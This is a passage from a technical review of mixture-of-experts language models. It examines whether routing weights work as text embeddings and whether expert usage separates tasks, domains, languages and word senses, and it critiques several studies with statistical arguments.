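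Averaging the GloVe vectors of a text's words gives a score of 45.86 over the six tasks. This is higher than any of the unprompted results in the table, and higher than routing weights alone achieved with the prompt. The comparison is useful for assessing the token-identity account because it shows that an embedding can reach this level using only information about which words a text contains.

The prompted results do count against the strict form of the account, for a different reason. The template ends every text with the same token. If routing depended only on the vocabulary item, the last token's routing weights would be the same for every text, all cosine similarities would be 1, and the embedding could not rank any pairs. But the routing weights scored between 52 and 60 on STS, so the context must have changed them. The score does not show by how much, because it depends only on how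 the pairs are ranked.

Li and Zhou also compare their method with embedding models that need training. OLMoE's weighted sum scores 55.16, narrowly beating supervised SimCSE (53.53) and coCondenser (54.55), both small models from 2021. On STS alone, SimCSE scores higher, with 79.97 against 74.63.

### How different the two embeddings are

Li and Zhou argue that the gain comes from information in the routing weights that the last hidden state lacks. The last layer's router takes that layer's hidden state as input, so most of any extra information would have to come from earlier layers, which may contain information that later layers have overwritten.

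The researchers grouped the same texts twice with the k-means algorithm, once by routing weights and once by hidden states. Adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29. Normalised mutual information was also 0.29, the Jaccard similarity was 0.06, and 45.54% of the texts fell into matching clusters. The groupings clearly differ, but there is no baseline for how much difference to expect. Two k-means runs on the same vectors can also disagree, as can clusterings of hidden states from two different layers.

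In a second comparison, Li and Zhou used routing weights and hidden states to compute the similarity of each of the 6,216 sentence pairs in STS12, one of the similarity datasets. They did this under nine prompts, each asking for one word about a different property of the sentence, such as its meaning, sentiment or grammatical structure. The similarities from routing weights and from hidden states had an average rank correlation of 0.51. As a baseline, the hidden state's similarities under one prompt had an average correlation of 0.52 with its similarities under another. Li and Zhou read the 0.51 as a sign that routing weights and hidden states capture largely unrelated aspects of the text, but switching between the two changed the ranking about as much as changing the prompt did.

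They also counted errors on STS12, treating a pair as a failure if an embedding ranked it too far from its human rating. Among the pairs where at least one embedding failed, more than half were failures of only one of the two. This is less telling than it sounds. If two embeddings each fail on a share p of pairs, independently of each other, the expected proportion of single failures is

2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

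For p = 0.3 that is 82%, and it stays above 50% until p reaches 2/3. Two noisy measurements of the same thing would pass this test.

### What the gain could come from

The routing embedding uses every layer, while the usual hidden-state embedding uses only the last, so the comparison is uneven. Li and Zhou tried to correct for this in an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time. They used DeepSeekMoE with the one-word prompt on five STS datasets.

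| Embedding | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token, last layer | 60.40 |
| Hidden state, last token, mean of all layers | 55.03 |
| Hidden state, mean of all tokens, last layer | 32.78 |
| Hidden state, mean of all tokens and layers | 56.34 |
| Routing weights, last token | 61.18 |
| Routing weights, mean of all tokens | 46.03 |
| Best combination | 71.75 |

Using all the layers made the hidden state worse on average, but this does not rule out layers as the explanation, because the control averages the layers' hidden states into a single vector, whereas the routing embedding keeps each layer's weights separate. Averaging can cancel information out, and it favours layers whose hidden states are largest in magnitude. A fair control would rescale each layer's hidden state and concatenate them all. Even averaging raised the hidden state's score on STS12 from 51.99 to 59.82,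 most of the way to the routing weights' 61.97. Li and Zhou did not test the routing weights of a single layer, so it is unclear how much using many layers contributes to the routing weights' scores.

The routing weights' small lead in this table also depends on a suspicious STS15 score. DeepSeekMoE's routing weights score 65.86 on both STS13 and STS15, while in each of the other two models the prompted STS15 score was 10 or 11 points below the STS13 score. If DeepSeekMoE had a similar gap, its routing weights would average about 59 and fall behind the hidden state.

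Averaging the routing weights over every token lowered the score by 15 points. The routing of early tokens cannot reflect the rest of the sentence, and the average also includes the template's words. This average resembles a routing signature, although it uses weights instead of selections. Signatures may therefore understate what the routing at one well-chosen position reveals about meaning.

The choice of α may also account for some of the gain. Li and Zhou do not report how they set it, and choosing the value with the best test scores would have exaggerated the benefit. They probably did not tune it freely for each dataset, because the weighted sum sometimes scored lower than the hidden state. With the prompt, for example, OLMoE's hidden state scored 77.64 on STS15 and the sum only 73.81. Free tuning would almost always have avoided such losses, since setting α to 0 reduces the sum to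 the hidden state. A single value chosen for its good averages could still have inflated the results a little.

There is a separate reason to doubt the weighted sum's gain on classification. Without the prompt, the sum beat the hidden state by about 4 points in each model, but nearly all of that came from one of three datasets, in which the task is to identify toxic comments. On that dataset in DeepSeekMoE, the hidden state scored 57.69, the routing weights 53.32, the joined vectors 54.12 and the weighted sum 68.39. The weighted sum is a sum of similarities, not a vector, so MTEB's usual classifier cannot take it as input. Li and Zhou write only that they adapt the sum to the needs of each task. If they used a different classifier, that alone could explain why the weighted sum scored well above the hidden state when the joined vectors did not.

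Elsewhere, the simplest explanation is that averaging two imperfect scores cancels out some of their errors. Suppose two scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the human ratings and c with each other. If they have the same spread, their sum has a correlation of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c)

with the ratings. On STS12, DeepSeekMoE's hidden state scored 0.520 with the one-word prompt and its routing weights 0.620, and c averaged 0.51 across prompts. The formula predicts 0.656 for an equal mix and, in its general form, 0.663 for the best possible mix. The actual weighted sum scored 0.674. (The formula is exact only for ordinary correlation, so with ranks a small discrepancy is to be expected.)

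The arithmetic therefore explains nearly all of the gain on this dataset without assuming anything about the kind of information in the routing weights. Any second score would have helped as much if it were equally accurate and overlapped equally with the first. The hidden state under another good prompt might help as much, since the correlation between prompts is 0.52, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

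### Would other directions work as well?

It is also possible that the trained router contributes nothing of its own. A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen. A random matrix would do the same, and random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors. With m random directions, the typical error in a cosine is at most about 1/√m, or 0.03 for the 1,024 numbers in OLMoE's routing embedding. Random routers at every layer would therefore approximate fairly well how similar two texts' hidden states are across all layers, at least before the softmax. If random routers matched the trained ones on MTEB, the embedding's quality would come from the hidden states rather than from what the routers learned.

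Li and Zhou ran no such control, though it is fairly common in related work on topics other than text embeddings. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, replaces the hidden state at each layer with 64 random combinations of its numbers to see how well a probe still works. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses five random projections to 128 numbers in a study of routing.

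Ye and colleagues found that trained routers give the most weight to the coordinates of the hidden state that already have the largest values. A probe given only the top 2% of coordinates predicted the router's choice with 30–80% accuracy, compared with 1–2% for a probe given a random 2%. But a random projection mixes all the coordinates, so the largest values dominate its output too, and it could still produce embeddings similar to a trained router's.

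The closest available test is in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, where Do, Le and Tran (2026) replace each router row with a direction taken from the expert's own weights. For each expert, they compute the eigenvectors of two matrices derived from its weights, which are directions that those matrices stretch without turning. They then average the eigenvectors most similar to the expert's router row. This gives one direction per expert, so the new matrix and the resulting embedding are the same size as the originals. They test this embedding without a prompt on the same three models and six kinds of task.

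| Model | Hidden state | Router | Eigenvectors | Router and hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 29.9 | 34.3 | 40.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 32.1 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 35.9 |

As Li and Zhou found, the routing weights again outperform the hidden state in OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE but do worse in Qwen1.5-MoE. Combining the two helps in every model, but in OLMoE the gain over the routing weights alone is only 0.9 points.

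In all three models, the eigenvector directions produce a better embedding than the router's directions, although no router used them in training. The router's directions are evidently not the best set of that size for capturing similarity in meaning. This test can't serve as a random control, though, because the choice of eigenvectors depended partly on the router. Do and colleagues also built a version that averages an expert's eigenvectors without using the router, but they report its results only for reasoning benchmarks. When this version took part in routing, it raised gpt-oss-20b's average on those benchmarks from 48.8 to 52.7, compared with 54.1 for the version that uses the router.

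One of the paper's lemmas assumes that the experts' averaged directions behave like independent random vectors. If that were literally true, the eigenvector embedding would be a random projection that outperforms the trained router. The assumption is doubtful because the eigenvectors were selected for their similarity to the router rows. Only a test with actual random matrices, which the paper does not report, would show whether a random projection can outperform the trained router.

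### Do routing weights capture high-level meaning?

The clustering results are the most direct evidence on the claim about "high-level semantics", and they go against it. In one dataset the task is to group newsgroup posts by subject, and in the other it is to group the titles of medical papers by field, so both depend on a text's overall theme. If routing weights were especially good at capturing themes, they should have done best on these tasks. But with the prompt, OLMoE's routing weights scored 22.13 on the newsgroups, while its hidden state scored 38.96.

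Li and Zhou support the claim with ten pairs of similar sentences, five that only the hidden state got right and five that only the routing weights did. They conclude that hidden states are better when the wording changes superficially, and routing weights when a sentence is paraphrased. Some pairs fit this conclusion. For example, the hidden state matched "5.30 p.m" with "17h30", and the routing weights matched avoiding a catastrophe with preventing a disaster. But other pairs do not fit, including one that only the hidden state got right, which replaces "standards" with "norms" and "scarcely" with "hardly" and so is a paraphrase by synonym. Another, which only the routing weights got right, pairs a sentence about harm to small countries with a garbled version about harm to "babies".

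All ten pairs are also similar in meaning, so an embedding that gave every pair a high similarity score would get them all right. A more demanding test would include sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

The other argument for routing weights is that they are more stable across prompts. Under the nine prompts, their STS scores varied less than the hidden state's and were higher on average. Their similarity rankings also agreed more from prompt to prompt, with a mean correlation of 0.63 against 0.52. This stability is useful for a general measure of similarity, and it would fit the proposal that the router ignores surface features of the text. However, the routing weights may simply reflect less of the instruction than the hidden state does. A prompt that asks about grammatical structure should change which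 sentences count as similar, so an embedding that reflects the instruction should change with the prompt.

Do and colleagues tested robustness more harshly by inserting random strings of "AAA" into the texts, which adds nothing to their meaning. On STS, the router embedding fell from 39.9 to 5.1 in OLMoE, from 38.8 to 0.7 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 37.7 to 5.1 in DeepSeekMoE. The hidden state did just as badly, scoring between 0.7 and 3.7. Since routing depends on the hidden state, the damage probably happened before the router. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that routing inherits its similarities from hidden states.

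### Embeddings from MoE models since 2024

In later training-free work, Do and colleagues combine their eigenvector scores with the router's and reach averages of 39.7 for OLMoE, 45.8 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 41.1 for DeepSeekMoE without a prompt. All three are higher than in their rerun of the combination of router and hidden state, but only the Qwen1.5-MoE average is higher than the one Li and Zhou reported for their weighted sum. Do and colleagues also tune the balance between eigenvectors and router on data from the task itself, so the method is training-free only in that the model's weights stay fixed. On a dataset of emotions, OLMoE scored between 26.1 and 32.7 depending on this balance. The best of the three averages is about level with GloVe's 45.86 in the earlier comparison, although the datasets may differ.

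Developers who want good embeddings from an MoE model train it to produce them and use its output instead of its routing weights. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) introduced Nomic Embed v2, the first general-purpose MoE embedding model. It outperformed models of the same size on monolingual and multilingual benchmarks and was competitive with models twice as large.

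*Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025) trains parameters for particular tasks, so that the same text can have one embedding for search and another for classification. With this method, specialising the embeddings improved scores by 5.21 points on retrieval datasets, up from 3.27, and by 2.60 points across all datasets, up from 1.81, with the same training data and number of active parameters. The model is designed to divide its parameters by task, whereas any such division in an ordinary language model has to emerge during training.

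## Telling tasks, domains and languages apart by expert usage

Ordinary MoE models are trained without labels for task, subject or language, but they may still learn to use different experts for each. To find out, researchers pass labeled texts through a model and compare how often it uses each expert. The main difficulty in interpreting the results is that the words of a text usually reveal its labels too.

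### Four kinds of prompt in OLMoE

Avinash gave an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 for each of four tasks: writing code, solving mathematical problems, writing a story and answering a factual question. The model generated 32 tokens in reply to each prompt. A prompt's routing signature has 1,024 numbers, each of which is one expert's share of the selections at its layer. For example, a layer makes 40 × 8 = 320 selections for 40 tokens, so an expert that ran on 10 of those tokens has a share of 10/320, or about 3%. If all 64 experts ran equally often, each would have a share of 1.6%.

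To compare two prompts A and B, Avinash took the cosine similarity of their signatures at each layer and averaged over the layers:

sim(A, B) = (1/16) × Σ_ℓ cos(s_A(ℓ), s_B(ℓ))

The mean similarity was 0.84 for prompts with the same task and 0.62 for prompts with different tasks. This gap is 1.44 times the pooled standard deviation of the similarities.

Signatures look fairly similar even under random routing, because random choices spread over all the experts. Avinash therefore added two baselines. One shuffles the expert assignments within each layer, and the other simulates a router that picks experts uniformly at random. Pairs with the same task were more similar than the random router would make them, and pairs with different tasks were less similar. The second of these findings is the more robust. If each of T tokens picks 8 of 64 experts at random, the expected similarity is roughly

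T / (T + 7)

which is 0.82 for 32 tokens but 0.93 for 100. With longer replies, same-task pairs might not have beaten this baseline, although their own similarity would probably have risen too.

Avinash then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that scores each task by a weighted sum of the shares. It learned from four-fifths of the prompts and predicted the task of each remaining prompt. Avinash repeated this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, so that every prompt was tested once. The classifier was right for 74 of the 80 prompts (92.5%), while guessing would get about 20. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 97%.

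The signatures clearly contain information about the task, but the router may be assigning experts by vocabulary item alone. Neither baseline rules this out, and prompts for the same task tend to share words. The routing record also includes the tokens that the model generated, and code is full of brackets and indentation that stories lack.

The study lacks its most important comparison, a classifier that gets only the word counts. If that classifier also reached 92%, the routing would have added nothing. Another useful test would match the vocabulary across tasks. One prompt could ask for a Python function that finds prime numbers, and another for a story about a programmer who writes a Python function that finds prime numbers. The study also covers only one model, a limitation Avinash lists.

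Separation between tasks was weakest in the early layers and peaked around layer 13. Avinash suggests that early layers reflect wording and deeper ones reflect meaning, but vocabulary could produce the same trend. In *OLMoE*, the paper that introduced the model, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found that the link between vocabulary items and experts is also stronger in later layers. In those layers, expert choice depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read.

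Tasks can have different hidden states but the same routing, because the difference could lie entirely in the router-blind part of the hidden state. Avinash's further argument that routing must differ whenever the hidden states do therefore does not hold in general. In OLMoE, however, the measurements show that at least some of the difference is router-visible.

Similar patterns occur in other models. *ELDR* (2026), a paper on running MoE models efficiently, recorded expert use during generation in Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. When every request in a batch involved the same kind of task, the models activated 17–21% fewer experts per step than with a mixed batch, because the requests had more experts in common. For batches in a single language, the reduction was 3–10%. Here too, the effect of the task cannot be separated from that of its vocabulary.

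### Whether training produces task-specific experts

A model can do several tasks well without giving each its own experts. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, studied this with factual sentences built from templates such as "X is in Y", which yields "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain". They proved that a one-layer MoE model can handle a set of such tasks with one expert per task. In their construction, attention places the template and the subject in separate parts of the hidden state. The router uses only the template part, and the chosen expert looks up the answer for the subject.

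The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Nandakumar and colleagues therefore trained small one-layer models on relations from WikiData5M, a large collection of facts, with five templates and 200 pairs of names for each relation. In a model with seven experts and 20 tasks, ordinary training produced diffuse routing without a clear match between tasks and experts. Adding a load-balancing loss did not change this. A clear match appeared only when they added a term that explicitly trains the router to recognise the task:

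−(1/N) × Σₓ log p(x, eₓ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(x, eₓ) is the routing weight, for token x, of the expert assigned to its task. The term is zero if this weight is always 1, and it grows as the weight falls. Models trained with and without the term were about equally accurate.

These models have a single layer and select one expert per token, so larger models may behave differently. Diffuse routing can also differ slightly between tasks, and the routing maps that Nandakumar and colleagues present do not show whether a classifier could detect these differences.

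*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) describes larger models, with 15 billion parameters, whose training includes an explicit term that rewards using different experts for different kinds of text. The most detailed version distinguished 49 kinds: 24 topics in English, the same 24 in Chinese, and mathematics. In every layer, its expert use differed more between domains than that of a model with ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues had already found that the domain signal depends on how training balances the load across experts. How much routing reveals about a text's domain therefore depends partly on developers' training choices.

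### Near-null results on the Pile

*Mixtral of Experts* reports how often each of Mixtral's eight experts ran on texts from different sources in the Pile, a large text collection. It covers the first, a middle and the last layer. The distribution was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, even though the arXiv papers contain typesetting code. Only computer-generated mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution, mainly in the first and last layers. The narrow vocabulary of these problems may explain the difference, because hidden states in those layers are most closely related to the model's input and output tokens. The paper found clearer patterns for syntax. For example, the tokens that indent Python code always went to the same experts.

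Lasy and colleagues repeated this analysis in 2026 on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert E and each part u, they calculated a routing preference:

p(u | E) / p(u)

An expert's preference for a source u is the share of the expert's tokens that come from u, divided by the share of all tokens that come from u. For example, if code makes up 10% of the corpus and 12% of an expert's tokens, the preference is 1.2. Experts dedicated to one source would produce a few very high values and many values near 0. In all three layers that Lasy and colleagues examined, most values clustered tightly around 1, although some experts had strong peaks on code or arXiv papers.

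Lasy and colleagues explain this by proposing that each expert handles many narrow, unrelated kinds of text. One expert in their study responded both to a type of instruction in the C programming language and to spices and herbs. If an expert's specialities are scattered across the Pile, its totals for broad sources will be close to average.

### Stronger domain differences in OLMoE and in images

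Muennighoff and colleagues found much larger differences in OLMoE. They measured the share of each domain's tokens that went to each expert, which would be 12.5% under random routing. Many experts were well above or below this level on specialised sources, and one expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from arXiv papers. Usage was much more even on C4, a broad collection of web pages. Mixtral's experts stayed close to the 25% expected by chance in that model on the same measure, so the contrast reflects a difference between the models.

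Muennighoff and colleagues believe that Mixtral's experts started as copies of part of an existing model, and suspect that this left them too alike to specialise. OLMoE also has eight times as many experts per layer, so each can be narrower. The contrast with gpt-oss-20b is partly a matter of emphasis, since Lasy and colleagues also saw strong peaks for some experts but based their conclusion on the spread over all experts and sources.

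Differences in OLMoE's expert usage between domains are poor evidence that its router detects domains, because they closely follow differences in vocabulary. In layer 7, one expert that is often used for arXiv papers specialises in measurement tokens such as "GHz" and "sq". Another, among the most active on books, specialises in words for family members. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words.

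Vocabulary is a less obvious explanation when the input is an image. Vision-language models cut an image into patches and process each patch much like a token, but a patch is not an entry in a vocabulary. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied three such models with MoE layers and found that many experts activated far more often for images than for text, or the reverse. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for example, 462 experts received at most 5% of their activations from text when the input contained equal numbers of patches and text tokens.

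One analysis of domains took the hidden states of image patches and text tokens from 12 datasets, found each one's nearest neighbours, and measured what share of them had the same label, which would be about 8% by chance. Neighbouring patches matched more often on dataset than on average colour or position in the image, while neighbouring text tokens matched more often on part of speech than on dataset. These hidden states are the router's input, so the test indicates what the router could respond to, but not whether it does.

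A method called ExpertLens multiplies an expert's router row by the model's output matrix to score every vocabulary entry. An expert counted as medical, for instance, if at least nine of its ten highest-scoring entries were medical terms. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, experts labelled as medical, mathematical or related to satellite and aerial images ran most often on datasets from the matching field. The match was weaker for mathematical text.

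Marsili and colleagues also compared 200 kinds of object within a single image dataset, which removes differences between datasets. Objects further apart in meaning shared fewer experts, with a correlation of −0.38 over 19,900 pairs. This is consistent with routing by meaning, but related objects often look alike, so appearance may account for part of the correlation.

### How weak preferences add up

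A classifier could still succeed on data where single experts show a near-null result. Suppose an expert runs on 12.5% of tokens in prose and 15% in code. The ratio is only 1.2, which would hardly stand out among the preferences that Lasy and colleagues plotted. In a text of 47 tokens, we expect the expert to run about 5.9 times in prose and 7.1 times in code. The count varies from text to text with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. The best cut-off on this count would classify only 60% of texts correctly.

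A classifier can do better by combining many experts. If n experts each separate the two domains by δ standard deviations, independently of one another, the difference between the domains in their total grows in proportion to n. The random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The total therefore separates the domains by δ√n standard deviations. If the domains are equally common and the variation follows a normal distribution, the accuracy is

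Φ(δ√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With 16 features and δ = 0.5, the value in brackets is 0.5 × 4 / 2 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 84%. With 64 features it is 0.5 × 8 / 2 = 2, and the accuracy rises to about 98%. (If some experts run less often on code, the classifier subtracts their counts instead of adding them.)

Real features are correlated, which usually makes the gain smaller. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ, the total separates the domains by

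δ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

standard deviations. The table gives the resulting accuracy for δ = 0.5.

| Number of features | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 16 | 84% | 74% |
| 64 | 98% | 77% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 78% |

With a correlation of even 0.1, extra features soon stop helping because they largely repeat the same random variation. This limit doesn't apply when two experts share the same random variation but prefer different domains, because subtracting one count from the other cancels the variation and leaves the difference between the domains. Longer texts also help. Four times as many independent tokens would double δ, but the gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts.

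Whole texts might therefore still be classified accurately from the routing records of Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, despite the near-null results, but only a classifier trained on those records could show whether they can. The 92.5% for OLMoE also does not require an expert for code or an expert for stories. Avinash explicitly does not claim that individual experts correspond to recognisable skills.

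### The same texts in different languages

*OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on an early open MoE model, found no significant specialisation by domain or programming language but relatively clear specialisation by natural language. *ELDR*'s savings were larger for tasks than for languages, so this ranking doesn't always hold.

A text's vocabulary identifies its language even more readily than its domain. Bengali and English have different scripts and so share few tokens apart from digits and punctuation. A router that used no context could therefore still send the two languages to different experts. Parallel texts, which are translations of the same content, hold the subject matter fixed, although their vocabulary still differs. Any difference in routing between two translations must therefore come from the language or its tokens. Shared vocabulary cannot explain similar routing if the translations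 have few tokens in common.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared English with 12 other languages on parallel texts from the FLORES-200 translation dataset. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. Because translations do not correspond word for word, they averaged the routing weights over all the tokens of a text at each layer. They then compared the averages P and Q of two translations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

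JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here M is the midpoint of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of Pᵢ × log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) over all experts. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no experts in common. If one text's weight falls evenly on experts 1 and 2, and its translation's weight falls evenly on experts 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.5. Routing weights tend to become more concentrated in later layers, and Bandarkar and colleagues also adjusted for this.

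The divergence from English was typically high in the first and last layers and lower in between. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed it for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE showed it only from the third layer on, because its first layer sent all languages to the same few experts.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different measure. They counted how often each expert ran on parallel passages from Belebele, a reading test available in many languages. *RA-MoE* (2026), which describes a method for adapting models to new languages, also reports that routing is most similar across languages in the middle layers.

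Related languages had more similar routing, as did languages with similar scripts. Russian and Ukrainian formed one group, and Chinese and Japanese another. Chinese and Japanese are not related but have many characters in common, so shared tokens probably explain much of their similarity. Shared tokens are a less likely explanation in the middle layers, where routing also becomes more similar across languages with different scripts.

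One objection is that the middle layers might treat all texts much alike, whatever their content. Comparing each text with the translation of a different text would test this directly, since divergence should be higher if the routing reflects content. Neither paper's main analysis includes this comparison, but Bandarkar and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They compared English texts on medicine and mathematics with the general English texts in FLORES and found the greatest divergence in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages. The effect was weaker than for languages, and the medical and mathematical texts were written as instructions, so format may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that the middle layers distinguish between kinds of content more than between languages.

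The similarity in routing between translations is evidence that routing doesn't simply follow the written form of tokens. Routing could still depend only on token identity, though, because a router could send "dog" and its German equivalent "Hund" to the same experts wherever either word occurs.

### Routing similarity and performance across languages

Bandarkar and colleagues found that models tend to perform better in languages whose middle-layer routing is closer to that of English. They measured performance with Belebele, whose questions are about passages from FLORES. In the middle layers of OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95. It was weakest in gpt-oss-20b, at −0.40 to −0.60. With 12 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence from gpt-oss-20b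 alone is weak. The models score close to chance in Bambara, whose routing stays far from that of English in every layer.

Such a correlation could arise because models have more training data in some languages, which improves both their performance in those languages and how they represent them internally. To look for a causal link, Bandarkar and colleagues identified the experts that ran much more often on English mathematics problems than on general English text. They then raised these experts' logits in the middle layers while the model solved similar problems in 10 other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy in English fell slightly in all three models, so boosting these experts does not improve mathematics in general.

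The gains are small, and the researchers had to tune the threshold for choosing experts and the strength of the intervention for each model. But intervening in layers just outside the middle range lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that the similarity in the middle layers matters.

They also found that none of the experts specialised in mathematics or medicine were specialised in languages other than English. They counted an expert as specialised in a subject or language if the share of tokens on which it ran was at least 30 percentage points higher in that kind of text than in general English text. Few experts meet this strict criterion. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, only nine of 512 qualified for mathematics. Even if one in 20 of the 512 were multilingual, we would expect less than half an expert to qualify for both by chance. The lack of overlap is therefore weaker evidence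 that language and task are separate than it first appears.

### Switching off language-specific experts

Chen and colleagues tested what language-specific experts do by preventing the router from choosing them. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text in each language. Such experts were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. They blocked each language's exclusive experts in one group of layers at a time and gave the model mathematics problems in that language. The table shows how often the model answered correctly and how consistently it replied in the language of the question, as percentages averaged over eight languages.

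| Layers with blocked experts | Average accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Average language consistency | French language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 54.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Early | 73.1 | 6.8 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 48.0 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| Late | 78.4 | 20.4 | 56.9 | 3.6 |

Blocking the early experts often made the model misunderstand the question, especially in Swahili and Bengali. When the late experts were blocked, it frequently mixed languages in its reply, even when it solved the problem. French accuracy rose from 86.4% to 88.0%, although the replies almost never stayed in French. Blocking the experts of other languages had little effect, so the damage was specific to the language in question.

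Chen and colleagues interpret the small effect in the middle layers as evidence that these layers work independently of language. However, these layers had fewer exclusive experts to block, so we would expect a smaller effect anyway. Blocking the same number of experts in each group of layers would have been a fairer comparison.

An expert that often runs on one language may still be weak evidence of a single token's language. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often runs on Spanish will have many other roles, and that Spanish will be only a small part of what it processes. Suppose such an expert runs on 60% of Spanish tokens and 10% of all others, and that 1% of the tokens a model processes are Spanish. Only about 6% of the tokens that go to this expert are then Spanish. Over a text of 50 tokens, however, we would expect the expert to run 30 times if the text is Spanish and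 only five times if it is not, which makes the language much easier to identify.

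## The same word in different contexts: is routing set by the token alone?

Comparisons between tasks, domains and languages cannot fully separate the effect of the subject from that of the vocabulary. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a word fixed and changing only the text around it. If the router then selects different experts for that word, the context must have caused the change.

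### The case for routing by token

*OpenMoE* states the token-identity account most strongly, calling it context-independent specialisation. The researchers counted how often each of the 32 experts in a layer processed particular tokens, and found that each token went mostly to a few experts. For example, "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" is both an article and the start of "another", yet each still went mostly to a few experts. Similar tokens also tended to share an expert. The most common tokens for expert 31 included "can", "will" and "would", while those for expert 30 included "have", "has" and "had".

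The account can also explain apparent specialisation by subject. Expert 21 processed an unusually large share of code and mathematics, and the tokens most associated with it included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

These preferences formed early. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 billion tokens, and the routing of "ed" and "an" was almost identical from copy to copy, even though the mix of training data and the training objective changed. They suspect that the assignments reinforce themselves, because an expert that has often processed a token handles it better than one that hasn't, so sending the token elsewhere raises the prediction error. They suggest removing the trainable router after the first phase of training. DeepSeek's latest models go further and use fixed hash routing in their first few layers.

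The account predicts that a classifier given the routing will do no better than one given the list of tokens. Researchers have tested this on reasoning steps. The account also predicts that a word will keep the same experts when its meaning changes, but Li and Zhou's results with the one-word prompt already rule out the strict form of this prediction. The remaining questions are how far context changes the routing and whether the changes follow meaning.

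The counts in *OpenMoE* can't show whether the token alone sets the routing. Suppose "bank" refers to a river half the time and to finance the other half, and the router sends the river uses to expert 4 and the finance uses to expert 9. A count over all occurrences would show two experts out of 32, which looks like routing by token, even though the context decides every case. Also, "ed" and "an" have little meaning of their own for context to change.

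### Word senses in Switch Transformers

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) tested the second prediction on Switch Transformers. These early MoE models have an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which writes one. Each MoE layer has between 8 and 128 experts and selects one per token.

They took word pairs from SCWS, a dataset in which people rated how similar two words are in meaning when each appears in a given passage. For each pair, they computed the similarity of the two words' routing weights with a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and averaged it over the layers. They then correlated these averages with the human ratings. They did this once with the words in isolation and once in context.

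| Experts per layer | Encoder, word alone | Encoder, in context | Decoder, word alone | Decoder, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Context raised the correlation in all five encoders. The decoder average barely changed, because the correlation rose by about 0.1 in the models with 64 and 128 experts but halved in the one with 32. Arnold and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to context increases with the number of experts. The encoder gains roughly fit this, at 0.06–0.08 for the three smaller models and 0.14–0.16 for the two larger ones. The trend is tentative, though, because there is only one model of each size and the result for the 32-expert decoder is so odd.

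The correlations for isolated words are compatible with the token-identity account, since a router that uses only the token can still send similar words to the same experts. Only the gain in correlation from adding context is evidence against that account. Part of this gain may arise because words in context are more like the training data, which rarely contains a word on its own. SCWS also mostly compares different words, as only 8% of its pairs repeat the same word.

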